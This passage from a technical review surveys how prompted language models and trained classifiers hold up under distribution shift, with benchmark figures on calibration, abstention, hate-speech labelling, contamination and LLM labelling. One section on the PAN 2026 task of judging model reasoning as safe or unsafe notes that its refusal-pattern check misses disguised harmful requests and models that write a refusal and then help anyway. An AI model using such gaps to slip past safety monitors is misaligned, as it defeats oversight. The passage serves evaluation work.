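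Adding examples to the prompt can lower a language model's accuracy if they come from a different source from the test texts. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* (Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar, 2025) tested six families of open models on changes of subject and dialect, and on texts written to mislead classifiers. Accuracy dropped significantly when the examples and the test texts differed in these ways, and it dropped further as more examples were added. In ordinary training, extra examples from a different source usually still help, but less than examples from the same source as the test texts.

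The same researchers then replaced the examples in the prompt with a description of the new data. These zero-shot prompts did as well as prompts with examples from the right source. For the filter from the first section, the developers would tell the model that the posts come from video game chat and that players spell slurs with digits, rather than showing it labelled forum posts. This works only for differences that the developers know about, so if players start using a new code word, the description will be out of date too.

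Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, kept the examples but added explanations, having the model consider one for every possible label, not only the correct one. They report that this made the model considerably more robust on several language-understanding datasets. A user with even 50 labelled texts from the new source can compare all of these prompts on them, which is safer than relying on any one prompt to work in general.

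### Judging whether a model's reasoning is safe

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2026, PAN, a series of public competitions in text analysis, asked teams to classify such reasoning as safe or unsafe. The task is niche and safety-relevant, and its data includes a strong shift. The user's request might be openly harmful, harmful but disguised, or harmless but containing alarming words.

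Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, began with the usual approach of fine-tuning a classifier, the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on the test set. The table shows some of Condrey's other attempts.

| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |
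| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Five language models combined | not given | 0.551 |
| Two separate questions | not given | 0.640 |
| Two questions combined with further prompts | not given | 0.660 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50, so the fine-tuned classifier did worse than chance on the test data and the logistic regression did no better than chance.

Condrey reports that the reasoning averaged 40 to 56 steps in the training data and about 5 in the test set, and that the test set covered more than 15 languages instead of one. According to the class counts in PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* (2026), unsafe cases made up 15% of the training set, 44% of the validation set and 55% of the test set. If Condrey validated on the official set, the classifier had already worked despite a large rise in the share of unsafe cases, so length and language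 are the more likely causes of its failure.

The more successful design splits the task in two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic language model, judges whether the user's request is harmful, and a program searches the reasoning for refusals using over 100 text patterns in 22 languages. A case counts as unsafe if the request is harmful and the program finds no refusal. The length of the reasoning has little effect on either step, and the patterns cover some of the variety in language. The final system adds more prompts and the combined language models, and labels a case unsafe if any of them does.

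Using a language model was evidently not enough, because the five combined models scored only 0.551. Asking questions whose answers were less affected by the shift produced the larger gain. But the rule can clearly miss harmful cases. Whatever the reasoning contains, it counts a case as safe if someone disguises a harmful request well enough to fool Claude, or if the model writes a refusal and then helps anyway.

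The organisers' results confirm the score of 0.66, which came third among seven teams. The drop from 0.834 to 0.448 is Condrey's own figure, though PAN reports that strong validation scores often fell on the hidden test sets. Condrey also gives test scores for every design, and if those scores influenced the final choice, 0.66 slightly overstates how well the chosen design would perform on new data.

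The other teams' scores make the contrast between fine-tuning and prompting less clear. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, scored 0.65, almost the same as Condrey's final system. The winning team scored 0.75 with models that their developers had already trained to recognise unsafe content. The organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, scored 0.57. XLM-RoBERTa's poor result therefore seems to be due more to that model and how Condrey trained it than to fine-tuning in general. Broad pretraining, and especially earlier training on related safety data, seems to have helped whether or not the team then fine-tuned the model.

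Another part of the competition shows how a shortcut can cause such a failure. Teams had to distinguish human-written from machine-written solutions to problems. The training problems were all mathematical, but 84% of the test problems came from other fields, mostly business. Condrey's first classifier scored 0.97 in validation and 0.69 in testing. One of its cues was the heading "Final Answer", which one model often wrote in the training data but which never appeared in the test set. Condrey's winning system, which asked two Claude models and used a trained classifier only when they disagreed, scored 0.85. A pair of open language models scored only 0.72, while another team's fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.80.

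### Small language models as decision models

A typed decision model returns a probability for each option, so a shift in the data can damage its calibration as well as its accuracy. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues measured both in *SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026) for two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. They gave each model a numbered list of options, started its reply with "Best answer:", and read off the probability it assigned to each number.

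They tested the models as released and again after fine-tuning on four tasks: sorting news by topic, rating film reviews as positive or negative, answering yes-or-no questions, and answering school science questions. They treat these four tasks as in-distribution. After fine-tuning, they applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. This makes the model more or less confident without changing which option it ranks highest.

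The measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert accuracy_b - confidence_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions are in group $b$. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. Each cell in the table gives the value before and after fine-tuning and scaling.

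| Test data | 0.6B accuracy | 0.6B ECE | 4B accuracy | 4B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 73.3% → 78.5% | 0.18 → 0.02 | 91.1% → 91.4% | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| Bank customers' requests, 77 options | 18.4% → 19.2% | 0.47 → 0.11 | 55.4% → 56.3% | 0.40 → 0.13 |
| Financial tweets, 20 options | 27.6% → 38.2% | 0.58 → 0.11 | 60.2% → 59.5% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 43.4% → 46.5% | 0.35 → 0.10 | 71.0% → 71.3% | 0.26 → 0.08 |
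| News with very unequal topics | 78.0% → 89.0% | 0.19 → 0.05 | 86.3% → 87.4% | 0.13 → 0.05 |
| Familiar tasks with a near-duplicate wrong option | 59.3% → 69.3% | 0.28 → 0.08 | 89.7% → 89.1% | 0.10 → 0.08 |

Fine-tuning and scaling improved calibration far more than accuracy. Averaged over nine shifted test sets, expected calibration error fell from 0.289 to 0.087 for the smaller model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger one. Average accuracy rose from 57.5% to 64.2% for the smaller model but stayed at about 80% for the larger one. On the bank requests, the smaller model became hardly more accurate, but its average confidence fell from roughly 66% to at most 30%. The lower confidence can help a platform send doubtful cases to a person, but it doesn't help the model choose the right answer.

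Much of the drop in accuracy on bank requests comes from the number of options, not just from unfamiliar text. When Saeed and colleagues gave the fine-tuned 0.6B model 5 options per request instead of 77, its accuracy was 81.2%, about the same as on the familiar tasks. With 20 options, it was 62.0%. The gap between accuracy on bank requests and in-distribution accuracy is therefore partly due to the bank task being harder.

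Training on similar tasks can still make a large difference. Saeed and colleagues followed the method of an earlier study, which had included other data on customers' requests in its training mixture. That study's fine-tuned 0.6B model got 54.9% of the bank requests right. Saeed and colleagues deliberately left such data out and got 20.4% on the same benchmark. Labels from the new source also helped. The smaller model's accuracy on bank requests rose from 18.2% to 39.8% after training on 150 labelled examples, and to 46.8% with 300. Both results fit the view that extra training mainly widens the range of data familiar to the model.

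Even the label "in-distribution" is doubtful here. It refers to the fine-tuning data, but the first test took place before fine-tuning. All of these datasets had been public for years, and outsiders don't know which of them Qwen's developers used in pretraining. The changes that Saeed and colleagues made, such as adding a near-duplicate option, are easier to interpret because they leave the text unchanged. Adding that option lowered the unmodified 0.6B model's score by 14 points but the 4B model's by less than 2, which suggests that the larger model is better at telling similar options apart.

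### What abstention added

SHIFT-JEV also lets the model abstain. A small statistical classifier estimates the risk that an answer is wrong, using the model's probabilities, the number of options and, for the smaller model, whether the answer changes when the options are reordered. The model answers only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Saeed and colleagues choose the threshold on labelled data so that, with 90% confidence, at most 10% of answers to similar inputs will be wrong. This guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of input, so they tested how well it held on the shifted data.

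The table compares the full system with two simpler rules. The last column for each model shows the number of tests, out of 27, in which more than 10% of the answers were wrong. The tests used nine shifted datasets, each with three separately fine-tuned models.

| Rule for abstaining | 0.6B: answered | 0.6B: wrong | 0.6B: over 10% | 4B: answered | 4B: wrong | 4B: over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
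| Highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned risk, uncertainty only | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full system | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |

Without abstention, the smaller model gets about 36% of the shifted cases wrong and the larger one about 20%. Abstention therefore removes most errors, but a person or another system has to handle 40–67% of the cases. The learned risk score was clearly better than the highest probability alone, probably because a probability of 60% means something different with 2 options than with 77. The rest of the system, which includes measuring how far an input is from familiar data and applying a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs, added almost nothing.

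These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of abstention, because a dataset on which the model answers nothing counts as having no errors and staying within the 10% limit. The smaller model could safely answer hardly any of the bank requests or financial tweets, because even the 5% of its answers with the highest confidence were wrong 30–60% of the time. For inputs like these, the owner learns from abstention that the model is unsuitable, but still has all the work to do.

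Meeting a stricter limit on the error rate takes more labelled data than many niche tasks have. When Saeed and colleagues lowered the limit to 5%, the full system abstained on every shifted case with the smaller model and on almost every one with the larger. A model that gets 2 of 100 labelled test cases wrong still fails the 5% limit, because the 90% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 5.2%. Owners of safety-critical systems may want a limit well below 5%, and would need hundreds or thousands of labelled cases to show that a threshold meets it.

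Abstention was least reliable when the list didn't contain the correct option. Every answer was wrong in these cases, but the full system abstained on only about 40% of them with either model. For the larger model, this ranged from 14% to 72% between training runs. A separate test offered 15 possible requests and "none of the above", and half of the customers' messages fitted none of the 15. Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model was right 68.0% of the time and the larger one 86.8%, only 4 or 5 points below their scores on the familiar tasks. The two tests used different data, but they suggest that owners should always include a "none of the above" option instead of relying on low confidence to reveal a missing class.

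## Prompted models against trained classifiers on specialised labels

Many niche tasks use labels that only a few specialists apply, such as the codes for faults in medical devices. A language model's training data may include few examples of those labels in use, even if the texts look ordinary. Comparisons with trained classifiers show how much this matters, and how many labelled examples a classifier needs to outperform a prompted model.

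### One model in place of 24 published methods

Šuppa and Kopčan ran a comparison with the typed decision model Jev. They screened 18,201 papers from four series of language-processing conferences, published between January 2024 and September 2026, and chose 24 by hand to cover many kinds of task. In each of the 24, a program picks a label, gives a score or ranks candidates. They expected 15 of them to be hard, and fixed the list before seeing any of Jev's answers.

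For each paper, the researchers replaced the published method with Jev and kept the test data and the measure of success. The prompts contained no labelled examples. Their instructions came from the paper's own prompt or annotation guidelines, with each label's definition quoted word for word. When a task had too many labels for one question, the researchers split it into several questions. For 1,154 medical codes, for example, they asked Jev about broad categories first and then about narrower ones.

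Jev matched or beat the original paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a score up to half a point lower as a match. On eight of those 12, the paper's method had not learned from any of the task's labels. Where the method had learned from them, Jev matched or beat it on only 4 of 38 test sets, and two of those four methods had used only small labelled samples. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score. The table gives some examples, including the original paper's score for a prompted language model if it tried one.

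| Task | Labels | Measure | Jev | Paper's method | Paper's prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a research paper | 53 | accuracy | 79.0 | 70.2 | 54.9 |
| Whether a chatbot refused a request | 3 | accuracy | 87.0 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Whether advice on everyday life is unsafe | 2 | macro F1 | 78.4 | 96.5 | 74.4 |
| Role of each sentence in an Indian court judgment | 7 | macro F1 | 52.0 | 77.0 | 8.0 |
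| Codes for problems with medical devices | 1,154 | macro F1 | 32.9 | 54.0 | 43.0 |
| Attack technique in a security report | 737 | top choice correct | 44.0 | 77.0 | none |

Jev did best when a label's name was enough to apply it, as with the topics of research papers. It matched the paper's method on five of the six test sets with two labels, but on none of the five with more than 300. A likely reason is that Jev is given only a name and a short description for each of the 737 attack techniques, while a trained model has been trained on examples.

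Šuppa and Kopčan also sent Jev's requests to other typed decision models, from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft. Each got the same kind of result as Jev (at or above the paper's method, between it and the prompted model, or below both) on 37 to 41 of 45 test sets. The researchers deliberately included hard cases, so the 12 successes in 46 are not an estimate of how often a prompt would be enough in general. They also report that they could not tell from a task's description whether a prompt would work, so users have to try it on labelled data.

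### Rules that a label's name leaves out

Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to annotation conventions, which are rules that annotators followed but that the label's name doesn't state. For example, one dataset of hateful posts has a label called "Incitement to Violence", which annotators also gave to posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. The annotators gave this label to 150 of the 900 test posts, while Jev gave it to 85, as a person who knew only the label's name might.

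They attributed four shortfalls to large sets of labels with uninformative names, including the medical codes and the attack techniques in the table. Another came from rounding Jev's probabilities to two decimals, and 11 more had other or unclear causes.

These attributions are judgements that a language model drafted and one of the researchers checked, changing 7 of the 34. Conventions played a smaller role in a more direct test. When the researchers added 65 sentences stating conventions to the original prompts, the average score rose by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). It rose by 14.4 points when they instead replaced the prompts with the best questions a computer search found and fitted a small statistical model to the answers.

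Stating conventions added more than 9 points with two of the three sets of sentences for tweets labelled as for, against or neutral towards a topic, but the gain was close to zero for several other tasks. Writing the known rules into a prompt was a poor substitute for labelled examples. Conventions may cause more errors than these gains suggest, because the 65 sentences cover only rules that a language model had put into words, and annotators may also follow habits that nobody has noticed.

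A comparison of two nearly identical models also hints that the meaning of labels matters. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Nimble-9B, a typed decision model. Its developers had added a small set of weights to the open language model Qwen3.5-9B and trained them on 2,676 synthetic decisions. On sentences from financial news, Nimble's macro F1 was 12 points lower than Qwen's. Nimble labelled 285 of the 565 neutral sentences as positive, compared with 159 for Qwen.

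The annotators judged these sentences from an investor's point of view, so good news about a company could be neutral. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic training examples reflected a different idea of what counts as positive. They couldn't check this because the training data are not public. But the extra training clearly made the model worse at this task, even though it improved calibration on two sets of requests to digital assistants.

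### What 500 labels buy

Šuppa and Kopčan then gave several methods the same 500 labelled training examples for 13 scoring tasks on which Jev had fallen short. They chose eight of the tasks because the gap was large and seemed to come from conventions, and added the other five by a fixed rule. For each method, they measured what share of the gap it closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with a prompt only}}{\text{paper's score} - \text{score with a prompt only}}$$

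For the unsafe advice in the table above, an increase from 78.4 to 93.1 closes 81% of the gap to 96.5.

One of the methods leaves Jev unchanged and searches for better questions to ask it:

1. A language model writes several versions of the question, and Jev answers each one for 400 of the labelled examples.
2. For each version, a logistic regression learns to predict the correct label from Jev's probabilities.
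3. The language model sees the four best versions and the worst errors, and proposes 20 new versions. This happens four times.
4. The best questions and combinations of questions compete on a separate validation set.

Because of the second step, a question can be useful even when Jev answers it incorrectly. If Jev tends to return 60% "positive" for sentences that annotators call neutral, the regression can learn to map that answer to "neutral". On the eight large-gap tasks, the full method closed 72% of the gap, compared with 35–40% for an ordinary search, which keeps the questions that lead Jev to pick the right label.

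The table gives the median share of the gap closed across all 13 tasks and the number of tasks on which each method came within half a point of the paper's score or exceeded it.

| Method | Median gap closed | Reached the paper's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities (400 labels) | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Searching for better questions | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuning a smaller language model (usually RoBERTa or DeBERTa) | 59% | 3 of 13 |
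| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model | 97% | 6 of 13 |

The difference between 72% and 59% does not justify preferring the question search. The 95% interval for the 72% runs from 41% to 97%, and the two methods' average accuracies were within 2 points of each other once the researchers excluded one task on which fine-tuning was unstable. The advantage of the large fine-tuned model is better supported, since it was clearly more accurate than the question search on six tasks and clearly less accurate on none.

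Niche projects may not have enough labels to use these methods. Besides the 500 training examples, every method except the simple adjustment used a validation set of 376 to 1,000 labelled examples to choose between versions, so these methods needed about 900 to 1,500 labels in total. The methods are cheap to run. A search for better questions cost a median of $1.66 in fees, not counting the cost of developing the method, and fine-tuning the large model took about an hour on one H100 data-centre processor.

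The results also show that published scores quickly become outdated, because a newer model can beat them even with few labels. On HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, the large model scored 70.0 after training on 500 labels, compared with 64.0 for the paper's own method. Matching a paper's score in the first comparison therefore doesn't mean that Jev would match a classifier trained today. However, the researchers had to rebuild the HateXplain test set, and nearly all the cases where 500 labels beat the published score involve test data that they rebuilt in some way. Some of the gain may come from easier test examples.

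### How many labels it takes to overtake a prompt

Iqbal and colleagues directly measured how many labelled examples a trained model needs to overtake Jev. They trained DeBERTa, a language model often used as a classifier, on random subsets of 100 to 5,000 labelled examples and compared each version with Jev on the same test data. They did the same with Qwen3.5-4B, a larger language model, but only with 100, 500 and 2,500 examples. They counted a model as having overtaken Jev when the whole 95% interval for its macro F1 minus Jev's was above zero.

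| Dataset | Classes | Jev | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels Qwen3.5-4B needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 0.514 | 0.703 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Sentiment of financial news | 3 | 0.752 | 0.870 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question (TREC-6) | 6 | 0.922 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 64 | 0.908 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
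| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.978 | 0.980 | more than 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

Trained classifiers need the fewest labels to overtake Jev on the datasets where Jev is least accurate. On HateXplain, even a logistic regression on word frequencies overtook it with 500 to 1,000 labels. The number of classes probably matters as well, since 100 labels can't include an example of each of CLINC150's 150 classes. With 100 labels on that dataset, DeBERTa scored 76 points lower than Jev, while Qwen3.5-4B, which could already interpret the class names, scored less than 3 points lower. The table covers only five datasets, which also differ in subject and text length, so it can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of Jev's accuracy.

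The counts somewhat understate the labelling required, because Iqbal and colleagues chose settings at every budget using a separate labelled set of 498 to 2,994 examples. When they repeated the experiment using a fifth of each budget to choose settings instead, DeBERTa overtook Jev at the same points, but Qwen3.5-4B no longer overtook Jev on CLINC150.

For the two assistant datasets, every model also received a short list of 18 to 22 options that always included the correct one. In practice, another system would have to choose the list. When the researchers trained a simple system to do this, it left out the correct option for 6–7% of requests, and every model's accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points.

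Rare classes increase the labelling work far more. About 31% of HateXplain's posts are hateful, so 250 labelled posts include about 77 hateful ones. If 0.7% of a platform's posts are hateful, as in the random tweets from HateDay, finding 77 of them requires labelling about 11,000 randomly chosen posts.

### When only the mix of classes changes

The same study simulated prevalence shift by drawing new test sets with different proportions of each class. Jev's calibration worsened only slightly more than DeBERTa's. In the main test of 50 shifts, the difference was clear only for financial news, where Jev's expected calibration error rose by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's. When Iqbal and colleagues averaged over 2,000 shifts, the difference was 0.4 points for financial news and at most 1 point on any dataset.

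The errors models already made on the original test data mattered much more than the average effect of the simulated shifts. The researchers set a confidence threshold for each model so that it answered about 80% of cases. On the original HateXplain test set, 42.4% of Jev's answers above its threshold were wrong, compared with 22.4% for DeBERTa. On financial news, the figures were 20.5% and 7.9%. Some shifts were much worse than the average, however, and one raised Jev's error rate on HateXplain by 22 points.

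Correcting a prompted model for a new prevalence is harder than correcting a trained one. Saerens and colleagues' repeated correction starts from the class shares in the training data, but a prompted model has no such shares for the task. Iqbal and colleagues instead used the model's average prediction on a sample of unlabelled posts. Suppose a model gives posts an average probability of 45% for hate, but only 31% are hateful. Starting the correction from 31% would push the probabilities up further, as if hate had become more common, even when nothing has changed. Starting from 45% leaves them unchanged until the average moves.

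On shifted samples of financial news, Jev's calibration error was 0.107 without a correction. A correction that started from Jev's average prediction lowered it to 0.089, but one that started from the true class shares raised it to 0.172. On shifted samples of HateXplain, a correction fitted to labelled examples lowered the error from 0.271 to 0.071, while the label-free correction lowered it only to 0.254. As in Saerens and colleagues' own tests, only the share of each class changed, which favours such corrections.

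### Hate speech under four definitions

Most comparisons test a trained classifier on data from the same source as its training labels, which gives it an advantage that it may lose in use. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) removes this advantage for part of its test. It uses four English datasets: the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset (posts written to fool classifiers), the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, HateXplain, and HateCheck (short test sentences). The main comparison reduces the labels to hateful or not hateful and gives each prompted model the dataset's definition of hate.

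| Model | Dynamically Generated | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 |
| Decider, a small open decision model | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.730 |
| GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI language model | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 |

DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, had a macro F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on new posts from the same source as its training data. That is about as good as or better than the best of these prompted models did on the two collections of real posts. But when Paschalides and colleagues trained it on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, it scored 0.429 on the Dynamically Generated posts and 0.273 on HateCheck, where a program that labels every sentence harmless would score 0.238. A team without labels for its own platform may therefore do better with a prompted model than with a classifier trained on someone else's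 posts, even if the classifier scores higher on its own benchmark.

The comparison between sources doesn't isolate the effect of new data, because the datasets also differ in their definitions, their annotators and the origin of their posts. Some of the drop comes from differences in what counts as hate. Training on the Dynamically Generated posts carried over well to HateCheck (0.845), probably because people wrote both sets to test classifiers.

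Prompted models can receive a new definition without retraining, but providing one did not reliably improve their answers. Paschalides and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without the dataset's definition and label descriptions. In 28 comparisons, agreement with the annotators clearly rose in 8, clearly fell in 8, and did not clearly change in 12. The definition often changed many answers even when the overall score barely moved. For one model on the Dynamically Generated posts, it changed 21% of the answers, correcting the answers for 7% of all posts and making them wrong for 14%.

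Part of the explanation may be that the annotators did not follow the definition. Khurana and colleagues found contradictory labels for attacks on men in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, so a model that applied the corpus's definition perfectly would be marked wrong on some of those posts. For HateXplain, Paschalides and colleagues could not confirm which definition the annotators used, so they borrowed one from an earlier dataset with the same three classes. Their test measures agreement with annotators, so it can't show how faithfully a model applies a policy. To measure that, a platform would need posts that people had carefully labelled under the policy.

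Splitting the definition into separate questions didn't solve the problem either. The researchers asked, for example, whether a post targets a group and whether it is abusive, and counted it as hateful only if both answers were yes. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, this clearly improved 6 of 30 results and clearly worsened 11. Requiring every answer to be yes removes false alarms, but one wrong "no" means a hateful post is missed. On HateCheck, Decider's recall fell from 76% to 17%. Condrey's two questions had helped because the shift barely affected their answers, but splitting a question doesn't have this benefit when the parts are as hard to answer as the original.

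The benefit of labelled examples is clearest in separating hateful posts from merely offensive ones. On HateXplain's original three classes, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.604, lower than a logistic regression on short sequences of words and characters (0.639), and labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hateful. Similarly, Iqbal and colleagues reported 0.514 for Jev and 0.645 for a similar logistic regression. In Šuppa and Kopčan's test, a language model given 500 labels scored well above prompted Jev. The three results suggest that much of the difficulty is in knowing where these annotators drew the line, which a simple classifier can partly learn from examples but a much stronger language model can't guess without them.

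None of these datasets is a random sample of posts. Between 24% and 69% of their test examples are hateful, and GPT-5.1's low precision on random tweets shows how much less precise a prompted model can be when hate is rare. Even on HateXplain, where nearly a third of the test posts were hateful, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

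Price is a stronger argument for decision models. On HateCheck, Jev cost $0.033 per thousand sentences and GPT-6 Sol cost $1.177, while their macro F1 scores differed by 1.6 points. At these rates, checking the roughly 51 million English tweets posted on the day HateDay covers would cost about $1,700 with Jev and $60,000 with Sol. Both figures are probably too low, because real posts are often longer than HateCheck's sentences.

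### Terrorist attacks and the value of specialised pretraining

Developers can also prepare a model for a niche by pretraining it on texts from that field before fine-tuning it. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) measured the benefit for sorting descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types, such as bombing and hijacking. On attacks from 2017 onwards, ConfliBERT, a language model pretrained on texts about armed conflict, classified 79.3% correctly. ModernBERT, pretrained on general text and fine-tuned on about 171,000 earlier attacks, classified 75.5% correctly.

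The two models were almost equally good at recognising bombings (an F1 of 0.96 for ConfliBERT and 0.95 for ModernBERT) and kidnappings (0.91 and 0.92). At least half of the gap of almost 4 points in accuracy must come from errors on attacks other than hijackings, sieges with hostages and unarmed assaults, although Meher attributes almost all of it to these three types. These types make up at most 696 of the 37,709 test attacks, so even a model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than 2 points.

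One candidate is the label "Unknown", which grew from about 4% of all labels before 2017 to 11% afterwards. Its use depends on both what happened and how much the database's compilers could find out. That makes the label hard to learn from a description, and a change in how often the compilers used it would look like a shift in the data.

Meher raised the penalty for missing rare attack types during training, so that a missed hijacking counted about 136 times as much as a missed bombing. The model still did not classify the rare types reliably, because there were only 613 hijackings to learn from and weighting them more heavily adds no new examples. Either model could be used to count bombings, but a researcher studying hijackings would have to check the results by hand.

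### Test data that the model has already seen

Contamination favours a prompted model, just as testing on data from the same source as the training data favours a trained classifier. A test is contaminated when its examples were part of the model's training data. The model may then repeat memorised answers, or may have learned the annotators' habits from similar examples. Either way, its score overstates how well it would do on a private task. Šuppa and Kopčan's comparison may have this problem, because most of its test sets are public and the models' training data are not.

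Iqbal and colleagues' results suggest how much earlier exposure can raise a score. The version of Nimble they mainly tested, whose extra training used only synthetic examples, scored 0.872 on TREC-6. A later version, whose training data include public TREC questions, scored 0.963, almost the same as a fully trained DeBERTa. The higher score doesn't prove that the model memorised test questions, since practice on similar questions would also help. But a user who took 0.963 as a zero-shot result would expect far too much of the model on a new kind of question.

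Removing test examples that models may have seen before can also mislead. Of the 1,076 test requests in HWU64, 614 also appear in another public dataset. Removing them lowered every model's score by 2 to 6 points, even for classifiers trained only on HWU64's cleaned training set. Prior exposure is unlikely to explain the drop in those classifiers' scores, so the remaining requests were probably harder.

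*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to tables of data. The researchers asked language models to classify rows from 32 real datasets without any labelled examples. They included eight datasets that appeared after October 2024, which the models were less likely to have seen. For comparison, they gave 16 labelled rows to TabPFN-3 Plus, a model for tables. According to the researchers, models of this type learn from synthetic tables, so if TabPFN-3 Plus scores lower on the newer datasets, those datasets should be harder. The table shows the average AUROC.

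| Model | 24 older datasets | 8 newer datasets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no labels | 0.731 | 0.664 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-14B, no labels | 0.699 | 0.657 | 0.042 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus, 16 labels | 0.736 | 0.693 | 0.043 |

GPT-4o mini's scores fell slightly more than TabPFN's on the newer datasets, but Qwen3-14B's did not, so there is little sign that memorised data explain the scores. A separate test, which asked a model to recognise each dataset and fill in missing cells, found signs of leakage in only 2 of the 24 older datasets. But eight newer datasets are too few to rule out a modest effect. Elsewhere, the paper gives TabPFN's averages as 0.772 and 0.695, a drop of 0.077, which would mean that TabPFN lost more than GPT-4o mini. The cut-off date is also less reliable for Qwen3, which came out in 2025 and might have been trained on data from late 2024.

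The zero-shot scores are too high for another reason. When a model ranked the classes the wrong way round and got an AUROC below 0.5, Grushina and colleagues replaced it with 1 minus that value, so 0.42 became 0.58. A user could make this correction only with labelled data, because without it they wouldn't know the ranking was wrong. If the researchers made this change before testing whether the models beat random guessing, that test means little, because no score could then be below 0.5.

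A classifier trained on 16 labels is also a weak baseline. On the older datasets, TabPFN's AUROC rose from 0.772 with 16 labels to 0.845 with 64, higher than any language model reached with 64 examples in the prompt. The language models gained little from more than 16 examples. They were small or fairly old, so current models might do better.

Grushina and colleagues suggest a way to predict when a language model needs no labels. They created 35 artificial datasets of increasing complexity and found that zero-shot AUROC fell towards 0.5 as complexity rose, but it was only about 0.6 even on the simplest dataset. Because the data has no real subject, a model can't use what it knows about fields such as medicine or finance. The threshold they derive may therefore not apply to real data, where that knowledge is the main reason to use a language model.

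Removing the real column names and the task description lowered the average AUROC of the four larger models by between 0.08 and 0.14. Real names let a model use training knowledge about, say, blood pressure, but they can also help it recognise a public dataset from its training data, so this experiment can't fully separate knowledge from contamination.

The best case for a zero-shot model was data that included free text, such as product reviews or job descriptions. On eight such datasets, GPT-4o mini, given only the text, had an AUROC of 0.687, while TabPFN with 16 labelled examples scored 0.539. That is a large advantage, but at 0.687 the model would still rank nearly a third of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order.

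## Language models as labellers, data generators and rewriters

A team with few labels can combine a language model with a smaller trained classifier. The language model can label the team's data, write extra examples, rewrite unusual inputs or turn them into lists of numbers, while the classifier does the sorting. The language model's errors can still affect the final answers, in a way that depends on which of these tasks it does.

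### Labels from a language model

A team can use a language model as a labeller by writing its policy into a prompt, having the model label a large sample of raw data, and checking some of the labels against experts' labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. The system labels over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review.

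They compared several labellers with a single trained human reviewer, treating experts' labels as correct. The table shows how each labeller differed from that reviewer, in percentage points, for one of two policies.

| Labeller | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
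| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 |
| Majority of three language-model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |

Claude missed many more violations than the reviewer, while Gemini flagged more harmless items. Classifiers trained on their labels would therefore learn different versions of the policy.

Whether such errors do lasting harm depends on their pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, from systematic ones, which always go the same way for a certain topic, style or group. Suppose a share $p$ of posts of some kind are truly abusive, and the labeller gives each post the wrong label with probability $e$, regardless of what it contains. With enough training data, the classifier's score for such posts approaches the share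 that the labeller marked as abusive:

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If $e$ is 10%, posts that are abusive 80% of the time get a score of 74%, and posts that are abusive 20% of the time get 26%. The scores are less extreme than they should be, but both stay on the correct side of 50%.

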